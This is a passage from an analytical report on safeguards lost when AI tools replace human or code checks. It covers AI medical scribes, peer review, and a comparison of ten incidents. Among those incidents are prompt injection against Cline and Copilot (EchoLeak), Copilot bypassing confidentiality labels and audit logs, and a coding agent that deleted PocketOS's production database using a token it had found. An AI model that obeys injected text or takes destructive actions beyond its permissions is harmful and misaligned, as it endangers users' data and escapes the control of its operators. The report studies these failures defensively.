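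A confidential manuscript may now be shared with a language model service as well as with people. ICML's permissive policy allowed referees to upload papers to services that limit how long they keep data and do not train on it. Authors have to trust each referee to choose such a service and set it up correctly. Of the answers in which ICML's referees specified their kind of access, 59% named a standard version and 16% named one licensed by an employer or university. Kim and colleagues could not tell from these answers whether the referees had met the privacy conditions.

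Responsibility is easiest to preserve as a formal rule, because a conference can hold referees to everything they submit, whatever tools they used. Among ICML referees who used a model, 83% said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews. They gave this assurance after writing the reviews, and nobody checked it against the papers.

Organisers can also keep the AI's opinion separate. In 2026 the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Labelling lets an area chair weigh the AI review as one opinion, but it cannot stop a human referee from privately consulting the same model.

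NeurIPS is running an experiment that addresses several of these problems. Volunteer referees review some papers without AI. For others, they may use a model built into the reviewing site, with or without structured guidance. The site logs every exchange, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each was written under. NeurIPS has not yet published results. The logs should show whether referees ask the model to explain a paper or to judge it. ICML could learn this only by asking the referees.

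## Clinical notes drafted by software and signed by a doctor

Many people who were not at a visit rely on the doctor's note about it. Another doctor may use it to choose a treatment, a pharmacist to query a dose, an insurer to decide a claim, and a court to establish what happened. They can't repeat the consultation, so they assume that the author was present, wrote from what they saw and heard, and would have noticed a false statement while writing it.

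Medical coders rely on the note being accurate. According to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, coders read the summary of a visit and choose the standard codes for the diagnoses and services on the insurance claim. A coder can tell whether a code matches the note, but not whether the doctor examined the patient.

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to sign. The doctor is still in the room but reads the note instead of writing it. Typing "no known allergies" requires a doctor to think about allergies, at least briefly, but a doctor may approve a page containing those words without thinking about them.

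### From the recording to the signature

Speech recognition first turns the recording into a transcript and labels the speakers. A language model then turns the transcript into a structured note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Doctors have dictated notes to software for years, but *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that dictation converts words the doctor chose, while an AI scribe also interprets a conversation.

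| Stage | How an error can enter | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation through an interpreter | The interpreter drops or changes something the patient said | Someone who speaks both languages |
| Recording to transcript | A drug name comes out wrong, or a remark goes to the wrong speaker | The doctor from memory, or anyone with the recording |
| Transcript to note | The model adds a finding, drops a symptom or records a plan as done | The doctor, or anyone who compares the note with the transcript |
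| Signature | The doctor overlooks an error | The patient, or a later doctor who notices a contradiction |

In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two products copied 11 and 12 of the 20 interpreter errors in simulated consultations into their notes. Of the ten errors in the patient's words, one product copied eight and the other copied all ten. The same errors would probably have misled a doctor writing by hand, so this weakness is not new.

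Doctors catch some transcription errors. Haque, a doctor with a fellowship at the University of Toronto, told JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, that an AI scribe had recorded a patient from Iran as coming from Iraq, and another who had two drinks a week as not drinking. Doctors interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. A doctor who knows the patient will probably notice that error, but a medical coder or a pharmacist may not.

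Speech recognition can also insert text that nobody spoke, as Koenecke and colleagues documented in 2024. Products have changed since then, but invented text is still hard to catch because it appears in both the transcript and the note. Catching it requires the recording or somebody's memory of what was said. GAO warns that some products may keep neither recordings nor transcripts.

### What the randomised trials measured

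Hospitals have good reason to want scribes. According to GAO, American clinicians work an average of 57 hours a week, including seven hours of administrative work. Two randomised trials published in late 2025 tested whether scribes reduce that burden.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or their usual methods for two months. Compared with the control group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could easily have been chance. Doctors used their assigned scribe in only about a third of visits, so the saving per scribed visit may have been larger. On a five-point scale, they reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with averages of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla. The trial recorded one mild adverse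 event.

The other trial gave a scribe from the company Abridge to 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in Wisconsin, who started in three waves. Its main aim was to measure burnout, which fell. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that time on notes fell by about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) a day after they excluded extreme values. They also report that 7,966 notes, seemingly scored by a language model, averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, apparently out of five.

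A larger, non-randomised study points to a similar time saving. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises research by Rotenstein and colleagues on 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time.

These results suggest a modest time saving but provide little evidence about errors. The first trial relied on doctors to report inaccuracies, and a doctor who overlooked an invented sentence could not report it. The Wisconsin scores are averages, which can stay high even if a few notes contain dangerous mistakes.

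Afshar and Baumann also point out that the vendor can change a scribe without telling the hospital. A doctor may learn which mistakes to look for, and an update may then replace them with others. The Wisconsin team therefore monitored its scribe for sudden changes and, according to Consultant360, observed none.

The Wisconsin health system has also reduced the number of clinicians using virtual scribes from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million. Virtual scribes are typically people who listen remotely and write the notes. If these scribes were people, the change also removed a second person who might have noticed an odd statement.

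### How often the drafts are wrong

To count errors properly, someone has to compare each note with what people said. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some were recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote others. Language models compared the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts and proposed 13,678 possible errors. After the less important ones were filtered out, a panel of models rejected every remaining one it could defensibly reject.

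The panel confirmed 618 errors, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. For telephone consultations, two of the products recorded the patient's history as physical examination findings. In one note, a patient whose name was inaudible was called "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another, a patient with chest pain was recorded as allergic to aspirin because the answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient urgently needs.

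Many hospital systems would take a patient's name and sex from the patient record, but these products had no record to use. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. In blind checks, a doctor among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both also accepted nearly every proposed error they saw, including ones the panel had rejected, so these checks do not show that the panel set the right threshold for counting something as an error.

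The measured error rate depends heavily on where that line is drawn. Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again and asked the model to count as an error anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the vendor also explains what counted as an error.

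Doctors can also judge their own drafts, which is quicker but less reliable. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at a Californian health system rated 356 drafts from July and August 2024 without comparing them with recordings. The table shows these results alongside those of Fox and colleagues and Asgari and colleagues. In the Asgari study, which Fox's team cites, 50 doctors examined 12,999 sentences from model-written notes.

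| Study | What the percentages count | Invented or added | Left out | Wrongly attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Share of 618 errors | 29.3% | 23.1% | At least 4.5% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Share of sentences | 1.47% of the note | 3.45% of the transcript | – |
| Taylor and colleagues | Share of 356 notes | 11.5% | 18.0% | 9.3%, including other accidental inclusions |

Asgari's figures look much lower, but they are rates per sentence, not per note. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing an invention, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. Inventions probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the share of affected notes.

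The studies differ more on omissions. Biro and colleagues found that omissions made up 54% of the errors in one product and 83% in another. Fox's panel accepted few omissions because it could often argue that a missing fact was unimportant or appeared elsewhere in the note. Fox's and Taylor's teams got similar results when they counted affected notes, at 15.4% and 18% respectively.

Most errors that Taylor's doctors found were mild or moderate, but the doctors judged that 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

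### Notes that doctors write themselves

Doctors who write their own notes also make mistakes, and they don't always compose every sentence. In Wisconsin, 56 of the 66 clinicians used templates before the trial. A template can put a normal examination into a note without the doctor thinking about each finding. Copying is also common. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Wrenn and colleagues in which 54 to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes was duplicated. So the assumption that a doctor would notice a false statement while writing was already weak in places before scribes arrived.

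The most useful direct comparison comes from Palm and colleagues, a vendor's team whose work Fox's group summarises. They found invented content in 31% of software-drafted notes and 20% of doctors' own notes on the same consultations. The doctors' rate seems high, and it came from a single yes-or-no question, so a strict definition may have inflated both figures. Their ratio is probably more informative than either figure alone.

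A study by Reddy and colleagues found a stronger advantage for human-written notes. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five standardised visits, and 30 raters scored them without knowing who or what had written each one. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The largest gap was in a case of back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3, The Hospitalist reports.

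The clinicians in that study had no patients waiting, so their notes were probably better than usual. The scoring method is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an older test in which two raters' scores for the same emergency department notes barely correlated. In Wisconsin, notes written with the scribe matched the final billing diagnoses better than human notes did, scoring 6.87 against 5.94 out of ten. The higher scores may reflect more complete notes, but they do not prove the diagnoses were right.

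Scribe drafts seem to contain more invented statements than doctors' own notes, though perhaps not many times more. For a patient, the relevant comparison is between a doctor's own note and a scribe's draft that the doctor has corrected.

### How much a reviewer has to catch

Doctors using the scribe that Taylor and colleagues tested reported 142 problems in 356 drafts, or 0.4 per draft. At that rate, a doctor who produces 20 notes a day with a similar scribe would face about eight problems a day. On average, 2.3 of the 20 drafts would contain an invented statement, and about one would contain a potentially serious error.

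If a share *e* of software drafts contain an invented statement and the doctor corrects a share *c* of those, a share *e*(1 − *c*) of the signed notes still contain one. Human-written notes also contain invented statements, in a share *h* of cases. The reviewed drafts are no worse by this measure when *c* is at least 1 − *h*/*e*.

Palm's figures give 1 − 20/31, or 35%. Applying the 20/31 ratio to Taylor's 11.5% implies that 7.4% of human notes contain an invented statement. The true human rate is uncertain, so the table also shows results for a lower rate. Over ten working days, the doctor would receive about 23 drafts with an invented statement.

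| Human-written notes with an invention | Share of affected drafts the doctor must correct | Out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 35% | 8 |
| 5% | 57% | 13 |
| 2% | 83% | 19 |
| 1% | 91% | 21 |

Doctors may need to correct an even larger share of the affected drafts, because the doctors in Taylor's pilot could report only the inventions they noticed. If they noticed half, 23% of drafts would really contain inventions, and a doctor would have to correct 78% of those drafts to match a human rate of 5%. The scribe in this pilot dates from 2024, and better products would lower that share.

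Even a small share of missed errors can be a large number across a health system. *Beyond human ears* describes one where more than 7,000 doctors used scribes in 2.5 million consultations over 14 months. At Taylor's rate, about 130,000 of the drafts would have contained a potentially serious error. If doctors had corrected 90% of them, about 13,000 would still have entered patients' records.

Careful reading also uses up the time that a scribe saves. The 20 minutes a day saved in Wisconsin comes to one minute per note if a doctor writes 20 notes a day. Spending an extra minute checking each draft would cancel the saving.

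### Whether doctors notice the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

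When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, the moderately experienced group's from 81.3% to 24.8%, and the most experienced group's from 82.3% to 45.5%. If doctors caught 45.5% of invented statements, they would meet the requirement in the first row of the table above but none of the others.

Checking a note may well be easier than reading a mammogram, because the doctor was at the consultation and only has to remember it. But memory fades over a working day. The doctors in Taylor's study started rating their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and by then many had probably seen several other patients.

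Other experiments have found the same bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors followed a language model's diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong.

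A trial in ordinary clinics, however, offers some evidence that doctors did not simply copy a chatbot's assessment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors had a chatbot's help with their consultations, and a statistical test could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of doctors without it. But that chatbot gave advice, and the result may not apply to doctors who sign text that a model wrote for them.

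None of these experiments measured how many errors doctors catch when they sign a scribe's note. Editing records are only a rough substitute. Taylor and colleagues report that doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes completely unedited. The doctors were not necessarily careless, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, so they are unlikely to have all checked their notes equally before signing.

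A reviewer is probably more likely to miss an omitted symptom than a wrong drug name, because the wrong name at least appears on the page. Fox and colleagues think that a reviewer looking for something odd will also miss an invented detail that reads naturally, such as a date, but they did not test this.

Software can help check notes, but it is less helpful for finding omissions. In a companion study that Fox's team describes, language models were good at recognising notes with added or altered content but did little better than chance on notes with something missing. Two methods that listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note did better. One caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones, while the other caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

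After a doctor signs a note, the next reader may be a model. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested what happens when a note suggests a possible diagnosis that the record does not support and a model then summarises the patient's file. A clinician found ten such suggestions in the summaries, all still worded as possibilities, and standard quality measures did not detect them. The test used synthetic notes added to older hospital records, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

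### Regulators who count on the signature

Ontario's provincial auditor published the most detailed official findings in May 2026. The provincial procurement agency, Supply Ontario, had given vendors two simulated consultations and asked medical professionals to assess the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that all 20 scribes approved for purchase had made errors:

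| Error in the test notes | Approved scribes |
|---|---|
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 of 20 |

Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a scribe that scored zero for it could still have won approval. The vendors also produced the notes on their own premises, where they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but nobody watched them produce the notes.

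According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk objected that the tests involved products from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes clinician review. The first point is fair, and error rates may have fallen since, but the second depends on doctors reviewing the notes. 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026) reports that the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, also said practitioners will always review them. OntarioMD, which Supply Ontario consulted on the purchase, had issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had.

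The auditor recommended requiring that confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether it was feasible. Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy more weight but agreed to set minimum scores. A confirmation would make it clearer who is responsible, but it would not prove that anyone had read the text, any more than a click on an agent's approval prompt or a lawyer's signature on a brief does.

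Britain's definition of a medical device now relies on the same assumption. The Ontario auditor cited England's April 2025 guidance as a model because it told health organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But by August 2026, Fox and colleagues report, Britain's medicines regulator had taken the position that a scribe is not a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. The exemption depends on that review. According to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), the patient watchdog Healthwatch England reported that month that notes contained wrong drug names and diagnoses, and none of the 27 scribes in use was regulated as a device.

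Australia's regulator applies its medical device rules to AI scribes based on what the software does. The rules don't cover a scribe that only transcribes, unless it also adds a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state. Yesil (2026) writes in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* that the regulator examined 12 products and found that eight had functions that made them medical devices, though no supplier had registered one.

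NHS England also tells organisations to obtain a supplier's error rate and to audit their own notes. An audit of signed notes would show which errors remained after review, but not how many the doctors had caught. To measure that, a hospital could put known errors into draft notes of simulated consultations and count how many its doctors correct before signing.

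## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases contain ten failures, because the Copilot case includes three and the coding-agent case includes two, one at PocketOS and one at Amazon. The first table shows which check was missing in each failure, and the second shows how people discovered the failure and what they did about it.

| Failure | What people relied on | Who or what supplied it | Written down? | What took its place |
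|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram recovery | A reset link goes only to an address the owner gave earlier | Ordinary code on the server | Meta says it intended the rule | An AI support tool, and code that did not compare addresses |
| Cline | A stranger's bug report does nothing until a maintainer acts | Maintainers who read reports | Probably not | A model that could run commands |
| Copilot mail (EchoLeak) | An email does nothing until the recipient acts | The recipient | Only as staff training | Copilot's automatic retrieval |
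| Copilot labels | Software obeys a confidentiality label | People, and code in each program | Yes | A new rule built for Copilot |
| Copilot audit log | Every reading of a file leaves an entry | The file server | Yes | Entries about Copilot's activity |
| PocketOS | Whoever sends a valid command means it | Engineers, and scripts they wrote in advance | No | A coding agent with a token it had found |
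| Amazon | Engineers use wide permissions carefully | Engineers and, reportedly, a second approver | Unknown | A coding agent with an engineer's permissions |
| Court filings | Whoever signs has read the cited cases | Lawyers | Partly, in Rule 11 | Text from a chatbot |
| Peer review | The referee read the paper and judged it independently | Referees | Partly | Text or advice from a chatbot |
| Clinical notes | The signer wrote the note from what they saw and heard | Doctors | Only as advice to review drafts | A draft by an AI scribe |

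| Failure | Attacker needed? | Known length of the gap | Who found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram recovery | Yes | At least six weeks | Thieves, then Meta | Address comparison, promised before any relaunch |
| Cline | Yes | Seven weeks, and eight more days for the token | An outside researcher | Bot removed, tokens replaced |
| Copilot mail (EchoLeak) | Yes | At least four months | Outside researchers | Patch, with similar leaks in 2026 |
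| Copilot labels | No | About four weeks or more | Customers | Corrected code |
| Copilot audit log | No | About a year or more | Outside researchers | Corrected code |
| PocketOS | No | Unknown (the deletion took nine seconds) | The customer, after the loss | 48-hour delay on deletions |
| Amazon | No | Unknown (the outage reportedly took 13 hours) | Apparently Amazon, after the outage | Compulsory peer review |
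| Court filings | No | Since 2023, still open | Opposing lawyers and judges | Fines, warnings, some new rules |
| Peer review | No | Still open | Researchers and conference organisers | Bans, hidden marks, penalties |
| Clinical notes | No | Still open | Doctors, researchers and an auditor | Advice to review drafts |

Microsoft's customers had the rules on labels and audit logs in writing. Both rules failed, but having them in writing settled what counted as a fault, so nobody disputed that Copilot should have left labelled mail out of its answers. At PocketOS and Amazon, people disagreed about what had gone wrong, partly because no public rule made anyone responsible for stopping an agent from deleting things.

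How long a gap lasted depended mostly on how visible the failure was. Crane noticed the missing database within minutes, but a log with a missing entry looks the same as a log from a day when nobody opened the file. Most of the lengths in the table are minimums because the starting dates are uncertain. Office365ITPros asked whether the label fault had always existed or had arrived with a later change, and called on Microsoft to publish a post-incident report. None of the technology companies has said it found its gap by testing for it.

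### Seven assumptions, tested against the ten failures

The failures suggest seven general assumptions, some of which fit far more rows than others.

| Assumption | Where it was false |
|---|---|
| Text has no effect until a person acts on it | Cline, Copilot mail, hidden text in manuscripts |
| Another component does the check | All ten, in some form |
| Whoever holds a credential intends what it does | PocketOS, Amazon, Cline, Copilot mail |
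| Controls on one route cover every route | Copilot labels, Copilot log, PocketOS, Cline, probably Instagram, possibly Amazon |
| Whoever signs a text knows what it contains | Court filings, peer review, clinical notes |
| People and machines read the same document | Hidden text in manuscripts |
| Slow work leaves time to correct a mistake | PocketOS, Instagram, Cline |

Every case in the table assumes that another component does the check, but this explains little because it is close to the definition of a trust assumption. The description is more useful when two parties each leave a check to the other. For example, Cline relied on an approval step in its own release workflow, while the npm registry relied on Cline to control who held a token.

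Of the more specific assumptions, the one about routes fits the most failures. Railway delayed deletions made on its dashboard but not those made through its API. Microsoft's documentation, quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, warns that a label can keep content from Copilot in certain Office programs while "the content remains available" to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. The Amazon case fits only if the Financial Times was right that ordinary changes needed a second approval and Kiro's did not. An assistant or agent is usually a new route into an older system, and organisations tend to find out afterwards which controls they should have rebuilt for it.

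The assumptions about credentials and signatures arose for the same reason. A token proves only that the sender has it, and a signature only that someone signed, but people treated them as evidence of intent or knowledge because tokens and signatures were rarely used without them. An engineer rarely sent a deletion command without deciding to delete something, and a lawyer was unlikely to cite a case that nobody had found. A model can produce the command when nobody has decided to delete anything, or the citation when nobody has found such a case, and the token or signature looks the same.

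Hiding the text mattered in fewer of these cases than discussions of prompt injection would suggest. At Cline, the flaw involved an issue title, which everyone could see. Goldman reports that the EchoLeak email contained hidden instructions, but the recipient did not have to open it, so hiding them made no difference. Hiding the text did matter in manuscripts, because a referee was supposed to read the same pages. It would also matter if an organisation tried to make its model safer by having a person read everything first.

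Speed caused none of the ten failures, though it made three of them worse. A delay such as Railway's limits the damage but does not stop the wrong command.

### Attacks, accidents and checks that were already weak

Only three of the ten failures needed an attacker. Thieves exploited the flaw at Instagram and very probably the one at Cline, but nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak.

A repair has to be more reliable when there is an attacker. A safeguard that catches nine in ten accidents prevents most of the harm, but it offers much less protection against an attacker, who can keep trying and learn from each refusal.

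The cases also differ in whether a model misjudged anything. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed that a deletion would affect only the test environment. Chatbots invented court decisions, and AI scribes invented examination findings. But no model decided to ignore Microsoft's labels, because ordinary code was supposed to keep the labelled messages away from the model.

Peer review is unusual because an editor loses independent opinions when referees use the same model, even if every review is sound. A better model would reduce invented citations in court, but it would not make the referees' opinions independent again, and might make them less so by giving referees more reason to defer to it.

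Some old checks, such as comparing two addresses, were nearly perfect, but others were weak long before language models were added. Referees overlooked serious flaws, and doctors copied old text into new notes. Blaming the model for every error there overstates its effect.

### Whether these are ordinary permission faults

Meta and Amazon both deny that AI caused their incidents. Meta blamed a bug in separate code, and Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. Microsoft defended its access controls after the label fault, but conceded in a statement to the BBC, carried by GMX, that Copilot's behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience". If the companies are right, these failures are like those that badly set permissions have caused for decades, and they need no separate explanation.

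A case from February 2026 supports them better than their own incidents do. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes how harmless keys became dangerous without any misjudgement by a model. For more than a decade, Google had told developers that API keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret. A key identified a project for billing, and Google's instructions told developers to paste it into the code of a public web page.

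Google later released an API for Gemini, its family of language models, and let it accept the same keys. If a developer switched on the Gemini API for a project, anyone who found an unrestricted key that the project had already published could use it to open files uploaded to Gemini and run up charges. New keys were unrestricted by default. Google did not warn developers that their old keys now allowed this.

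Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with access to Gemini. Some belonged to large financial institutions and security companies. One was on a Google product's website and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Google first said the behaviour was intended, but reclassified the report as a bug a week later, after seeing examples from its own websites.

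Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) repeats developers' own reports of the bills that followed key thefts, including one of $82,000 within 48 hours.

In this case, the published keys stayed the same but came to give access to more, much as Hardy's compiler became unsafe when Tymshare let it write to another directory. No model read or decided anything, and any sensitive service that accepted the old keys would have created the same problem, even one unrelated to AI.

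So the objection is right about the API keys and Copilot's labels. It is also largely right about Instagram, where an ordinary web form connected to the same function would have given accounts away too.

Faulty permissions explain only some of the cases. Cline's shared cache was safe enough while its workflows ran fixed commands, but became dangerous once a model could run commands based on text from a stranger. In EchoLeak the permissions were correct, since the user was entitled to the data and Copilot searched with the user's access. No permission setting was at fault when a lawyer filed an invented citation or a doctor signed a note with an invented allergy.

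The PocketOS and Amazon cases are harder to classify because both involved overly broad permissions and an agent that used them badly, though for Amazon the claim about the agent comes from the newspaper's account. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but in this instance an AI agent did. One outage isn't enough to show which of them is right about the risk in general.

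An agent can raise that risk even if it is no more careless than a person, because it can send far more commands. Suppose one command in a million is a destructive mistake, whoever sends it. An engineer who sends 50 commands a day would make such a mistake about once in 80 years of work. An agent that sends 5,000 a day would make one about every 200 working days. These numbers are invented, but they show how an excess permission could seem harmless for an engineer's entire career and cause an accident within a year once an agent has it. Narrowing the permission would prevent the accident whether an engineer or an agent held it.

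Railway was in much the same position as Amazon but drew a different conclusion. Abdelwahab writes that a person running a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift. He adds that the assumptions behind Railway's API "are getting stretched". Railway had a reason to emphasise the agent's role, since its own API had lacked a delay, but it also changed the API.

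The companies' denials mostly concern single components. Meta says its tool worked, and Microsoft says its policies were intact. Both statements could be true, because two components can each work as designed while neither performs a necessary check. The objection is useful for planning repairs, since narrower permissions or a few lines of code would have prevented the harm at Instagram, Cline and PocketOS, and probably at Amazon. But it does not explain why arrangements that had caused no known trouble began to cause harm when a model started using them.

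### Which repairs have evidence behind them

Organisations have put the missing check into ordinary code, given it to a person, or relied on a better model. A check in code is the easiest of these to test. A few days after Microsoft repaired Copilot's audit log, *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reported an independent test. The site made the kind of request that had previously left no trace, and the log listed the file. One test is modest evidence, but it addresses the fault that Korman reported.

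Google's fix also replaced an assumption with a rule that software enforces. Since 19 June 2026, the Gemini API has rejected unrestricted keys of the old type, and Google planned to stop accepting any keys of that type by September. The new keys work only with Gemini by default, so a colleague who turns on Gemini can no longer inadvertently give a map key access to private files.

Wang and colleagues' survey of GitHub workflows provides the broadest evidence for checks in code. It was not a controlled comparison, but flaws were much rarer where the AI action had a built-in control over who could start it.

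Code repairs can also stop working, as part of the logging fix in Copilot Studio did, so one successful test is not enough if the software keeps changing. Other repairs have only been promised. Meta said it would correct the address check before relaunching its recovery tool, but nobody outside the company can confirm that until the tool returns.

Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts and ICML's ban on AI use by referees both provide discouraging evidence about human checks. Amazon has published no results for its compulsory peer review. The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, argues that extra approval steps in coding tools have limited value because people turn them off.

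UNC Law Library describes a change to one American state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Stating this previously unwritten assumption should make excuses harder, but the judge still has to rely on the filer's assurance that someone checked.

Improving the models has helped measurably, both in Nakibly and Babo's replay of real attacks and in work that retrained image models to decline. These improvements help more against accidents than against a determined attacker.

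No code repair for EchoLeak has restored the conditions under which a stranger's email did nothing by itself. Gruss told Goldman that a fix requires either ad hoc controls or a new design that better separates instructions from untrusted data. Microsoft added controls, and researchers got past them again in 2026.

Where an organisation can put a replacement check depends on which check it lost. Code can compare an address with the stored one, or a citation with a database of judgments, but it has no comparable record of whether a referee thought about a paper. Hospitals fall in between. If they keep a recording of the consultation, software can compare the note with it, though the methods tested so far still miss most omissions.

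### How failures reach the public record

These cases became public because someone noticed a failure and had a reason to publish it. American law requires aviation accidents to be reported, but nobody has a general duty to report AI failures, as the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* points out. The database therefore depends on events that the popular or research press has covered, and it describes its contents as "public incidents". A research assistant built much of the early collection from an existing list of links and the first three pages of Google results, and left out events that had caused no real harm.

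Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. Most contributors had submitted one report, but a handful had submitted hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. Richards and colleagues warn that this sampling heavily affects the database's statistics. They also cite several critics who find that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail to show developers what failed.

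The database also began recording companies' official responses in 2023, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. Meta, Cline, Microsoft, Railway and Amazon all gave some account of what happened. The comparison above depends on those accounts, and having them makes these incidents different from most of those in the database.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs another monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the monitor takes events from news outlets and uses language models to classify and summarise them. The OECD acknowledges that these events are probably only a subset of all incidents. The monitor collects articles for up to four days after an event and writes the summary when it adds the entry, so the summary can miss later corrections.

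Two OECD entries carry a notice that AI generated their summaries. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports significant data loss, although Railway recovered all the data. It also lists real estate among the industries involved, apparently because the model misidentified the kind of rental. *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) says that the label fault led to privacy breaches, although nobody has publicly reported a specific harm. A researcher who counted harms from such entries would be assuming that someone had checked them, which may not have happened.

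Finding an incident in several databases does not necessarily confirm it. A tracker at MIT applies a language model to reports from the AI Incident Database, so it inherits that database's gaps, and MIT warns of sampling bias. Charlotin keeps a separate record of court cases, but it includes only legal decisions, and Charlotin describes the universe of all fake citations as "necessarily wider".

Other failures go unrecorded because they do not meet a database's definition of an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain that an incident in their database must involve a harm or near harm, and that reports without one had piled up in the review queue. Computer security is better at recording flaws that have not yet hurt anyone, because researchers publish them and public catalogues assign them numbers. Companies that sell security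 tools also have a commercial reason to publish. Truffle Security's article on Google's keys, for instance, recommends the company's own scanner.

A firm in Poland whose software overpays a few travel claims has no researcher looking for the fault and no reason to announce it, so the error would probably never enter any database. This helps explain why seven of the ten failures come from technology companies and why most of the evidence is in English.

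Three in ten of the failures needed an attacker, but that share is no guide to ordinary offices, where unreported accidents may be far more common. The known lengths of the gaps probably understate how long such gaps last, because gaps that nobody has found have no end date. The cases include no organisations that added a model and kept the old check working, so they cannot show how often adding a model removes a check. Among the cases from technology companies, only the GitHub survey started with a large group of users regardless of whether anything had gone wrong, and it confirmed flaws in a small minority of their workflows.

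## Whether threat modelling would have found these failures

Threat modelling means methodically examining a system's design to find what could go wrong, and software teams have done it for more than two decades. In most of the software cases, it would have led the team to ask the right question about the missing check, though someone would still have had to test the answer. The older methods are much weaker where the missing check was a person's attention.

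### Diagrams and STRIDE

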